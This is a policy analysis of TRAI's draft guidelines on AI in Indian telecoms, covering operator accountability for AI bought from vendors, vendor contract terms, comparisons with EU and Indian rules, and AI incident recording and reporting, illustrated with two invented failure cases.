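Because the draft guidelines include systems that mix bought and in-house parts, an operator could not avoid responsibility for such a system by blaming the vendor. Suppose an operator buys a language model, adds its own tariff data, and the resulting chatbot quotes a customer the wrong roaming price. TRAI could hold the operator to account without first working out whether the fault lay in the model, the data or the connection between them.

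### Accountable to whom

The rule, as reported, covers the operator's obligations to TRAI. If a system bought from a vendor fails, the operator must explain and correct the failure, and cannot refer TRAI to the vendor instead.

Reports of the draft mention no new right to compensation for customers, so they would have to rely on existing law. In 2022 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a dispute over a Vodafone bill, that people can take telecom companies to the consumer commissions. The guidelines might help a customer in such a case, because an operator that skipped the recommended tests would find it harder to argue that it had taken proper care.

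The contract between the operator and the vendor determines who ultimately bears the cost. The draft apparently leaves the contract's terms to the two companies, but an operator that can't shift the blame to a vendor has a much stronger reason to negotiate them carefully.

### What operators buy

Free Press Journal notes that Nokia and Ericsson are building AI into advanced networks. Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea all buy radio equipment from both companies. The software that controls when a radio enters sleep mode may come with the radio, and the manufacturer keeps updating it.

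An operator can acquire AI it never ordered if a routine software release replaces a fixed rule with a trained model. Baburajan suggests that the draft could encourage operators to keep inventories of their AI applications. For equipment updated this way, an inventory would be accurate only if the manufacturer told the operator what each release contained.

Nokia has also introduced a platform with the chip company NVIDIA on which operators can build AI agents for network operations, according to EconoTimes. An agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, such as reading an alarm, running a test and changing a setting. The operator decides what the agent may do, so if an agent restarts the wrong router, the permission the operator gave it could matter more than any flaw in the platform.

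Customer-service chatbots often run on general-purpose models from a handful of large AI companies. The operator sends text to the model and gets text back, without seeing the training data or the model's internal workings. The operator may have no contract with the company that made the model. For example, an Indian software firm might build the chatbot on an American company's model and run it on a third company's cloud.

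Operators sometimes offer customers AI products that are not part of their telecom service. In 2025, Airtel offered customers free subscriptions to Perplexity, an AI search service, and Jio offered free access to Google's Gemini. If Gemini gives a Jio subscriber bad medical advice, it would be odd to hold Jio responsible under telecom guidelines, because Google runs the assistant and Jio only provided access. The draft reportedly covers AI that a company uses in its networks or services, which probably excludes such offers. TRAI should say so, because a bundled subscription could also be described as part of a mobile plan.

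### Is the rule fair to operators?

The operator holds the licence, chooses the system, decides where to use it and deals with the customer. If buying a system reduced the operator's responsibility, the operator would have a reason to buy its riskiest AI instead of building it. Customers would also have to find out who made the software before they could complain effectively. India's data protection act of 2023 similarly makes a company responsible for the personal data that a contractor processes on its behalf, whatever their contract says.

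TRAI's powers are also a reason to hold the operator accountable for AI it buys. They apply to service providers, and a software vendor without a telecom licence is not one. If the operator were not accountable, TRAI would often have no one else to pursue.

The main objection to TRAI's rule is that operators may be unable to prevent the failures they are held responsible for. COAI (2026) argued in a different TRAI consultation in June 2026 that operators are responsible for what they control, such as network performance, billing and customer support, and not for customers' devices, operating systems or apps. That distinction mostly supports TRAI's rule, because operators choose their traffic software, unlike their customers' phones. It supports the objection more when the vendor hosts the AI and can change it without the operator's permission.

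Operators can also test a vendor's model without seeing inside it. For example, they can give a spam filter several thousand labelled calls and count its mistakes. But they need the vendor's help to predict how the system will behave in conditions they haven't tried, or to find out why it failed, and a large vendor can refuse. Jio is an important customer even for Nokia, but a broadband provider with 10,000 customers will get an AI company's standard terms and can only accept them or go elsewhere.

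The reports on the draft leave unclear what "accountable" requires of an operator that was careful, though TRAI could clarify this in a sentence. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* tie responsibility to a company's role, the risk and the care it took. Holding the operator responsible for every outcome, regardless of care, would be hard to reconcile with that. A reasonable reading is that the operator must always explain and correct a failure, while any penalty depends on whether it chose, tested and monitored the system properly.

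### What the contract would need

An operator would want at least six things from a vendor. The time limits in the table are examples and do not come from the draft.

| Term | What the operator would ask for | Why it needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test evidence | Results from conditions like its own, with the test method | To carry out its assessments before launch |
| Logs | A record of each automated action, with the time, input data and software version | To find out what went wrong |
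| Notice of changes | 14 days' warning of updates that alter the system's behaviour, and a right to delay them | To test the new version first |
| Incident notice | A warning within an hour if the same product fails for any customer | To stop the failure before it spreads |
| Audit rights | Access to documents and a test system, for itself or an independent laboratory | To check the vendor's claims |
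| Indemnity | Repayment of losses caused by the vendor's faults | To recover its costs |

Vendors will have some fair objections. Open access for auditors could expose trade secrets, which is a reason to have a laboratory bound by confidentiality do the audit. A vendor may not want to tell Airtel about a failure at Jio, but it can describe the fault without naming the customer. An operator's right to delay updates is dangerous if it also covers security fixes, so the contract should let the vendor install those quickly and let the operator hold back other changes for testing.

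Lawyers will probably spend most of their time on indemnities, but logs and notice of updates would do more for customers. An indemnity pays out after the damage, vendors usually cap it, and it doesn't change the operator's position with TRAI. Notice of an update can prevent the damage, and a log can help end it sooner.

These terms also have to cover the vendor's own suppliers. A software firm that builds a chatbot cannot guarantee an operator 14 days' notice if the model company gives the firm none. Model companies often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model until the company retires it. An operator could require its vendor to use that option, which is easier than negotiating directly with the model company.

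Existing contracts are another difficulty. In September 2024 Vodafone Idea agreed to buy about $3.6 billion of equipment from Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung over three years. If TRAI's guidelines took effect in 2027, operators could be responsible for AI bought under contracts they signed before anyone proposed the rule. A transition period of about a year would let them renegotiate, perhaps starting with high-risk systems.

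### An overnight update that goes wrong

Energy-saving software is a good test of the vendor rule because it switches off parts of the network. The following case and its figures are invented.

At 2 am a vendor updates the energy-saving software that an operator uses across a large city. The software switches off a cell when its load falls below 10 per cent of capacity. The old version received the load as a percentage, from 0 to 100. The new one receives it as a fraction, from 0 to 1, but still compares it with 10. A cell at 85 per cent of capacity is now recorded as 0.85, so the software treats it as nearly empty and switches it off. Even a full cell has a load of only 1, so every cell is now below the threshold.

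Nobody notices at first, because the network is quiet at night and many cells would be asleep anyway. The software always leaves one frequency band on for basic coverage, so phones still show a signal. As people wake up, their calls and data crowd into that band. No alarm sounds because the equipment reports a planned sleep, not a fault. By 9 am, two million customers are struggling to make calls.

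The duty engineer needs to know that the software changed overnight. If the vendor gave notice, the engineer will suspect the update within minutes. Otherwise they may spend the morning looking for a power failure or a cut cable. Logs would help because they would show thousands of sleep commands, all from the new version and with loads below 1.

The vendor may be the only company that can see the whole problem. If it sent the same update to a second operator, that operator's engineers need a warning before their own morning rush. Without a duty to warn them, the vendor might prefer to investigate quietly first. Operators would report to TRAI depending on how severe they judged the incident to be, and TRAI would have to work out that two reports had the same cause.

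The engineer can then switch the cells back on immediately if the operator kept a manual override that works without the vendor's software. If only the vendor can reverse the update, two million people must wait for its support centre. The operator should refuse to buy such a system, whatever indemnity the vendor offers.

Suppose the operator credits each affected customer ₹10, which costs ₹20 million. It also owes business customers ₹12 million and spends ₹3 million on repairs, for a total of ₹35 million. The vendor charges ₹40 million a year and has capped its liability at half of that, so the operator can recover at most ₹20 million and bears at least ₹15 million itself. A shopkeeper who couldn't take mobile payments all morning gets ₹10, and would have to complain or go to a consumer commission for more.

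The vendor made the error, but the operator is also at fault if it let the vendor update the whole city at once. A one-day trial on 50 cells would have exposed the mistake. The draft requires operators to assess modifications, which they can't do if updates arrive unannounced, so in practice they must control when vendors install them. This requirement is sensible, and operators would have less reason to insist on that control if only the vendor were held responsible.

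### The European division of duties

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess whether the system meets the act's requirements. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must tell the provider and stop using the system.

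A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The act therefore guarantees some of what an Indian operator would have to negotiate.

The division is fairer than TRAI's rule in principle, because each company answers for what it can control, but it covers little in telecoms. The act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but energy-saving software probably isn't one, since its purpose is to cut electricity bills. The list excludes face matching that only confirms a person is who they claim to be, as a SIM check does. Spam filters aren't on it either. In the example, the European vendor would probably have had no high-risk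 duties to breach.

Those duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, so critical infrastructure falls under the December 2027 date.

The act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, require model companies to give documentation to businesses that build on their models. Indian operators have no right to these documents under the act, but they could ask for them. A vendor that has already written them for European customers would find it hard to argue that providing them costs too much.

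EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new product liability law that treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects, including those introduced by updates they control. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so it wouldn't compensate the shopkeeper for lost sales. Someone injured because an emergency call failed might be able to sue the vendor directly.

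### India's trusted-source rules

India already restricts whose equipment telecom operators can use. In December 2020 the Cabinet Committee on Security approved a directive that lets operators connect new equipment only if the government has approved both the product and its source. DoT wrote the requirement into licences in March 2021, and it took effect on 15 June that year. The National Cyber Security Coordinator decides which sources to trust, with the approval of a committee led by the deputy national security adviser. Section 21 of the Telecommunications Act of 2023, in force since June 2024, also lets the government require operators to buy equipment and services only from trusted sources.

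This gives the government direct power over vendors, which TRAI lacks. A manufacturer that refuses to answer questions about its ownership or the origin of its components can lose access to one of the world's largest telecom markets, a threat no single operator could match. It also means that small providers don't each have to investigate a vendor such as Nokia themselves.

But the rules deal with espionage and sabotage, and an honest supplier can still release a faulty update. The vendor in the example would have passed the screening, because its ownership and components would not have shown that it would confuse a fraction with a percentage. The 2021 licence terms also did not apply to updates to equipment already in the network. Approving every software release centrally would be a poor solution, because it would delay security fixes and officials would need to test each release on a realistic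 network.

The government could instead make disclosure a condition of trusted-source approval. Equipment makers would have to tell every Indian operator which products contain AI, notify them before changing how the AI behaves, and warn them all when it fails. Operators would remain accountable to TRAI, but even the smallest would receive the information they need. TRAI could recommend this to DoT, although the decision would also involve the security officials who run the scheme. The condition would not cover most chatbots, whose makers sell cloud services rather than telecom equipment, unless the government also used its power over services. For chatbots, TRAI could publish standard contract terms that small operators could jointly propose to their suppliers.

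## Recording and reporting AI incidents and harm to customers

The draft would require a covered entity to record and investigate all AI incidents, however small, EconoTimes reports. The entity would give each incident a severity level, which Free Press Journal lists as critical, high, moderate or low. It would report critical and high incidents to TRAI, in a format and within a time that TRAI prescribes, and keep the others in its own records.

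Even a chatbot in the low-risk category could cause a critical incident if it told thousands of people during a flood that they couldn't call the emergency number.

### A bank's passwords, blocked for three hours

The following case and its figures are invented. At 10 am, a large bank adds a fraud-reporting link to the text message that carries its one-time passwords. An operator's spam filter was trained on scam messages, many of which combine a bank's name, a code and a link, so it scores the new message as phishing.

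Most flags on Indian networks only produce a warning, but this operator has set its filter to block suspected phishing. The operator has some reason to be strict, since TRAI's *What's New* (2026) lists an 18 September release on stronger, technology-driven enforcement against spam.

The bank sends 400,000 of these messages an hour to the operator's subscribers. It notices that payments are failing and phones the operator at 11.15 am. At 1 pm an engineer overrides the filter and the passwords go through again. By then the filter has blocked 1.2 million messages to about 300,000 customers, because people kept asking for new codes. Most of them have lost some time or a purchase. One, who was trying to log in to stop a fraudulent transfer, has lost the money.

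### What counts as an incident, and how severe it is

Free Press Journal reports that TRAI has not yet defined the criteria for the severity levels or set reporting deadlines. No other published account gives the criteria or deadlines. Jagran calls the top two levels "extremely serious" and "serious" in Hindi, but a duty engineer could not choose between them from those labels alone.

The blocked passwords could fall into any of the four levels, depending on what the operator measures. The levels below are illustrations.

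| What the operator measures | Result | Level it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the network stopped working | None | Low |
| How long the failure lasted | Three hours | Moderate |
| How many people it affected | About 300,000 | High |
| The worst harm to one person | Loss of savings | Critical |

An operator that wanted to avoid reporting to TRAI could justify using either of the first two measures. Thresholds borrowed from network outages would not solve this. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, used a sliding scale that counted a telecom outage of two to four hours as significant if it affected more than 10 per cent of a country's users. The 300,000 customers are less than 0.03 per cent of India's consumer SIMs. Such a scale suits a cut cable, which stops all service nearby, but misses an AI error that stops one important kind of message.

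TRAI could instead name a few events that always count as high or critical, such as failed emergency calls, blocked banking passwords and the mass disconnection of genuine customers, and rate all other incidents by the number of people affected. Rating every incident by the worst harm to any one person would work poorly, because almost any failure on a large network will hurt somebody badly.

The word "incident" also needs a definition. The law blog Jus Corpus points out that Indian law doesn't define AI incidents, so companies can't tell how minor an error they must report. The problem is worse for recording, because no operator could investigate every mistaken spam flag separately. A workable definition would treat errors with a common cause as one incident, so the operator could record 1.2 million blocked messages as a single incident. It would count ordinary mistakes only when they exceed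 a rate the company has set in advance.

The *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, recommends standard national definitions of AI incidents, risks and harm. CeRAI's head, Balaraman Ravindran, also chaired the committee that drafted the national guidelines. The framework also recommends classifying harm by type, severity, scope, source and pathway, meaning how the fault reached the person harmed. TRAI could borrow much of this, although engineers would need a shorter list while restoring a service.

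### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline means little until TRAI says when it starts. Suppose TRAI allows six hours. If they run from the start of the failure, the operator must report the blocked passwords by 4 pm. If they run from the bank's phone call, the operator has until 5.15 pm. If they run from when the company assigns a severity level, and the committee that assigns it meets the next morning, the report isn't due until the next day.

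The fairest time to start a reporting deadline is when the company becomes aware of the incident, because nobody can report a failure they haven't noticed. However, this gives companies a reason not to look for failures. RBI's *AI Incident Reporting Form (Indicative Sample)* (2025), which a committee of the central bank drew up for financial companies, has separate boxes for when an incident happened and when someone detected it, so a regulator can question a gap of, for example, three weeks.

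### The reports operators already owe

Operators already report some failures to DoT, under its Telecom Cyber Security Rules of November 2024, and to CERT-In, the national agency for cyber incidents, under its directions of April 2022. They have also had to report major outages to TRAI since 2024. A duty to report data breaches, under the data protection rules MeitY published in November 2025, is due to start in May 2027.

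| Duty | What triggers it | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom Cyber Security Rules | An actual or potential risk to telecom cyber security | Central government, through DoT | 6 hours after becoming aware; more details within 24 hours |
| CERT-In directions | Listed cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems | CERT-In | 6 hours after noticing |
| Data protection rules (from May 2027) | A breach of personal data | Data Protection Board and the people affected | Without delay; full details to the Board within 72 hours |
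| TRAI's outage reporting | Loss of service across a district for more than 4 hours | TRAI | 24 hours after the start; cause within 72 hours of restoration |
| TRAI's AI draft | A critical or high-severity AI incident | TRAI | Not set |

The cyber security rules are the hardest to apply to the blocked passwords. Nobody attacked the network, so on a natural reading there was no security incident. But the definition includes potential risks, and the filter is a security tool that failed. A cautious operator, with six hours to decide, might send DoT a short notice. Within 24 hours DoT would want the number of users affected, the duration, the area, the effect on the service and the remedy. These facts are useful but don't explain why the model wrongly classified a bank as a fraudster.

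CERT-In's list covers attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. The operator's mistake was an accident, though the engineer may not know that at 11.15. If someone might have tampered with the filter, the operator should report this within six hours, but it probably doesn't need to report to CERT-In if the engineer rules out tampering by mid-afternoon. CERT-In's directions also require companies to keep their system logs for 180 days, which could help the investigation if those logs include the filter's decisions.

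The data protection act defines a breach to include accidental loss of access to personal data, if it compromises the data's availability. A lawyer could argue that an undelivered one-time password qualifies, but the argument would be weak because the bank still has all its customers' data and the password would have expired within minutes anyway. The duty to notify will also not apply until May 2027.

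TRAI's outage rule clearly doesn't apply. Every phone had a signal, and the failure lasted three hours, not four.

TRAI could therefore learn about the blocked passwords from press reports. The AI draft would fill this gap because it covers AI failures that involve no attack, data leak or outage. The operator would have to record and investigate the failure, and report it if it rated it critical or high. A face-matching system would fall into the same gap if it kept rejecting one group of applicants, which could go on for months without a security incident to report.

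### The research behind the duty

Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene defined telecom AI incidents as a separate class of risk in a 2025 paper, a year before TRAI published its draft. They found that the Telecommunications Act, CERT-In's rules and the data protection act do not cover failures such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

They also recommended that countries without a general AI law add AI incidents to their existing rules for each sector. In India, operators would have to report high-risk AI failures in a standard format, and an existing government body would collect the reports.

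TRAI's draft is close to Agarwal and Nene's proposal, but it bases reporting on the severity of the incident, so a serious failure of a system labelled low-risk would also count. This is an improvement because the original label may have been wrong. Their argument rests on a reading of the law, which is persuasive about what the rules omit but can't show how often such failures happen. India has no good figures on that, and collecting them is one of the better reasons to require reporting.

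Agarwal and Nene have also designed a common structure for AI incident databases. They found that existing databases lack detail and record events inconsistently, so they added fields for an incident's severity, causes and harm. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* reports that a draft standard from TEC, DoT's technical arm, calls for details of the AI application involved, the cause, the location, the affected sector and the severity of harm. TEC planned to start with telecom and digital infrastructure, extend the standard to other sectors and promote it abroad through the International Telecommunication Union.

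Recording AI incidents had some support in the telecom sector before TRAI's draft. At TRAI's February 2026 session on responsible AI, panellists called for common standards and an AI incident database, according to Goemkarponn.

### Two databases

EconoTimes describes a central database for AI incidents and a separate one for reports of AI-related harm to telecom users and how companies resolved them. Free Press Journal and Jagran both write that the operators would maintain these databases, so "central" more likely means that each company would keep its own records in one place than that TRAI would run the databases for the whole industry.

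The incident database would record what engineers know about each incident. For the blocked passwords, a useful entry would give the filter's version, the times of failure and detection, the change in the bank's message, the number of messages blocked, the person who overrode the filter and the correction. RBI's sample form has a good, plain question for this purpose about what the model was supposed to do and what happened instead, and another about whether a vendor was involved. TRAI has not published its own form.

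The harm database would rely on what customers report, and they often don't know that AI was involved. A subscriber who complains that a password didn't arrive won't mention AI, because they don't know that a model processed the message. If staff enter only complaints that mention AI, the database will stay almost empty, and complaints like this one will be recorded only in the ordinary complaint system.

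The operator could fix this by comparing every complaint with its incident records. When it discovers that the filter blocked the bank's messages between 10 am and 1 pm, it can search for complaints about missing texts in those hours and link them to the incident. Using complaints to detect incidents is even more useful. If a person or program is checking for clusters, forty complaints about missing passwords in half an hour might alert the operator before the bank phones.

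Keeping the databases separate protects privacy. Engineers need to know that 300,000 people did not receive their passwords, but not who those people were or which of them lost money. A shared incident number is enough to connect the records.

Published accounts don't indicate whether TRAI would have regular access to either database. If it receives only reports of critical and high incidents, it will miss patterns among the smaller ones. If one vendor's update causes a moderate incident at each of four operators, for example, TRAI may hear of none of them. A quarterly count of incidents from each operator, broken down by type of system, vendor and severity, would help TRAI spot such patterns, as well as operators that record suspiciously few incidents for their size.

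### Avoiding three reports about one failure

Suppose an attacker caused the bank's problem by sending the operator thousands of false spam reports about the bank, and the filter learned from them. The operator would have to report the incident to DoT and CERT-In within six hours, and also to TRAI if it rated the incident critical or high. Its security staff would have to prepare these reports while trying to restore the passwords.

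Jus Corpus warns that operators may not know which authority to notify and may therefore disclose incidents inconsistently. In March 2025, RegHorizon (2025) had already published comments on the government's draft governance report, calling for clarity on AI incident reporting and for aligned procedures.

The complaint about overlapping reports is fair, but it is mostly about paperwork. DoT and TRAI would need much of the same information: what happened, when, where and how many people were affected. TRAI could accept a copy of the report to DoT and ask for a page about the AI system a few days later. A single website that forwards each report to the right authorities would be better, though three agencies would have to agree on it. Dropping TRAI's reporting requirement to avoid the overlap would be a mistake, because accidents may not be reported anywhere else.

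### How quickly Europe wants to know

The European Union's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, and it defines them, which TRAI's draft apparently does not. Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

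The company that developed the high-risk system must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

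These duties are among the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so companies will not have to file the reports until December 2027 at the earliest. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

The blocked passwords would not be reportable under the European rules for high-risk systems even after 2027, because a spam filter is not on the high-risk list and an engineer reversed the disruption by lunchtime. TRAI's draft is broader and applies to every AI system a telecom company uses. That scope makes sense for a single-industry regulator, but it makes the missing severity criteria more important, since only those criteria would determine which failures are reported to TRAI.

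A 15-day deadline suits an investigation into whether a product is dangerous, but it is far too slow for warning other operators that a bank's new message may trigger their filters too. TRAI could ask for a brief report within 24 hours and the cause within 72 hours of restoring the service, the limits operators already follow for major outages. For critical incidents, it might want the first notice within six hours, to match the DoT and CERT-In deadlines. TRAI should accept guesses about the cause in the first notice, or companies will wait until they are certain.

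### Will companies report honestly?

Jus Corpus expects operators to be reluctant to report, and they have reason to be. A report could lead TRAI to look into other matters, such as how the company handles complaints. Journalists might also obtain it, or a customer's lawyer might use it in a compensation claim. As far as press reports show, the draft has no penalty of its own for either the failure or hiding it, so an operator that expects no one to find out risks little by not reporting it.

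Digital Watch reports that TEC's draft standard emphasises learning from incidents over penalising those who report them, and encourages self-regulation to limit the compliance burden. This approach may suit small failures, but voluntary reporting is too weak for an incident that affects 300,000 people, so TRAI is right to propose a duty to report.

American aviation has a good compromise. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which does not enforce flying rules. If a pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. TRAI could similarly promise not to penalise a company on the basis of a prompt and honest report, while treating concealment seriously. The promise should not affect customers' right to compensation, because TRAI should not waive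 a customer's claim for lost savings.

The two databases would also make it riskier for operators to conceal AI incidents, but only if TRAI compares them. For example, an operator that received 5,000 complaints about missing passwords one morning but recorded no AI incident that day would have to explain the discrepancy.

Operators can also say, sometimes sincerely, that they don't know whether AI caused a failure. The filter in the example might combine a trained model with fixed rules, and the messaging company that carries the bank's texts also uses software. An engineer can often find the cause by rerunning a sample of the blocked messages through the filter with the model switched off. If 980 of 1,000 get through, the model was the cause. If nearly all are blocked again, a fixed rule is probably responsible.

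This test takes time and needs stored copies of the messages or of the features the filter measured. A company should therefore report when AI is a reasonably likely cause, as in the European Union, and withdraw the report if it turns out to be wrong. Requiring proof first would favour companies that keep poor logs. Whether AI was the cause would matter less if the guidelines also covered fixed rules.

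Publishing reports is more difficult, because a detailed account of the failure would help other operators but also show spammers exactly which words and links the filter reacts to. Removing the operator's name would do little to hide its identity, since the market has four large companies and the bank's customers know which network they were on. Reports that TRAI keeps confidential may still become public, because anyone can request its records under the Right to Information Act of 2005. The Act exempts commercial secrets unless a larger public interest justifies disclosing them.

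Most of the useful lessons are not secret, though. For example, a month after an incident, TRAI could publish a note explaining that a spam filter had blocked genuine passwords after a bank added a link to its messages, and advising operators to test their filters on new wording before banks start using it. This would help operators and banks across the country without revealing the filter's threshold. TRAI could share the technical details only with operators and their vendors.

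The affected customers deserve to hear sooner. The data protection rules will require companies to tell people promptly when a breach affects their data, but reports of TRAI's draft mention no similar duty for AI incidents. Many of the 300,000 customers would assume the bank was at fault, and the one who lost money might never learn that the operator had blocked the message. A text that afternoon would cost very little and tell people where to complain.

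### How a harmed customer would complain

A subscriber who suspects the operator is at fault would begin with its complaint centre and get a reference number. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can appeal to an appellate authority inside the operator. TRAI makes the rules for this process but does not decide individual complaints. The subscriber can also take the operator to a consumer commission.

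TRAI amended its 2012 complaint rules in 2012, 2013 and 2014. In 2026 it proposed a fourth amendment, noting that people now also complain through apps, websites, chatbots and email (Indian Infrastructure, *TRAI releases draft Telecom Consumers Complaint Redressal (fourth amendment) regulation, 2026*, 2026). In its June response, COAI (2026) supported the aim of making complaint handling more transparent, accessible and responsive.

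TRAI issued the final amendment on 2 November 2026, three days after the AI draft. According to Hindustan Times' *TRAI mandates AI-led complaint centres, 16-hour human support* (2026), operators must run AI-enabled complaint centres around the clock and offer human support for 16 hours a day. The amendment also speeds up appeals, which could take up to 39 days under the 2012 rules.

A complaint about AI may therefore go to another AI first. For a simple question at midnight, this is better than a closed office. But for eight hours a day an operator need not have a person available, and a chatbot will probably handle a complaint about blocked passwords badly. It may see that the subscriber's phone has a signal and the bill is paid, and close the complaint as resolved. The operator would then have a second AI incident to record, because the chatbot would have failed the same customer as the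 filter.

The operator could avoid some of this by not letting the chatbot close complaints about blocked messages, spam labels, rejected identity checks or disconnected lines. The chatbot would record these complaints, and a person with the power to override the system would review them, urgently if the customer can't reach a bank or make calls. Automated decisions are most likely to have done harm in these cases, and the customer wouldn't need to prove that AI was involved.

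TRAI's new service-quality norms require rebates or longer plan validity for network outages of more than 24 hours, Business Standard reported on 1 December. A three-hour failure of one kind of message on a working network would not qualify. The customer who lost savings would have to persuade the operator or the bank to pay, or go to a consumer commission, and each company might blame the other.

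In that dispute the operator holds most of the evidence. The customer can show that they asked for a password and that money left the account 20 minutes later, but only the operator has the records showing that the filter blocked the text. TRAI could require operators to give complainants a written finding from the harm database, stating whether an automated system made the decision, whether the decision was wrong and what the operator did about it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that customers would have a right to this.

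Consumer law generally excludes services bought for a commercial purpose, so the bank would depend on its contract with the operator or with the company that sends its messages. A large bank can negotiate a good contract and get an engineer on the phone. A small clinic can do neither, and if the filter blocks its appointment reminders, it may find out only when patients stop turning up. The draft's harm database reportedly covers telecom users. TRAI should make clear that this includes people and businesses whose calls and messages don't get through, as well as the intended recipients.
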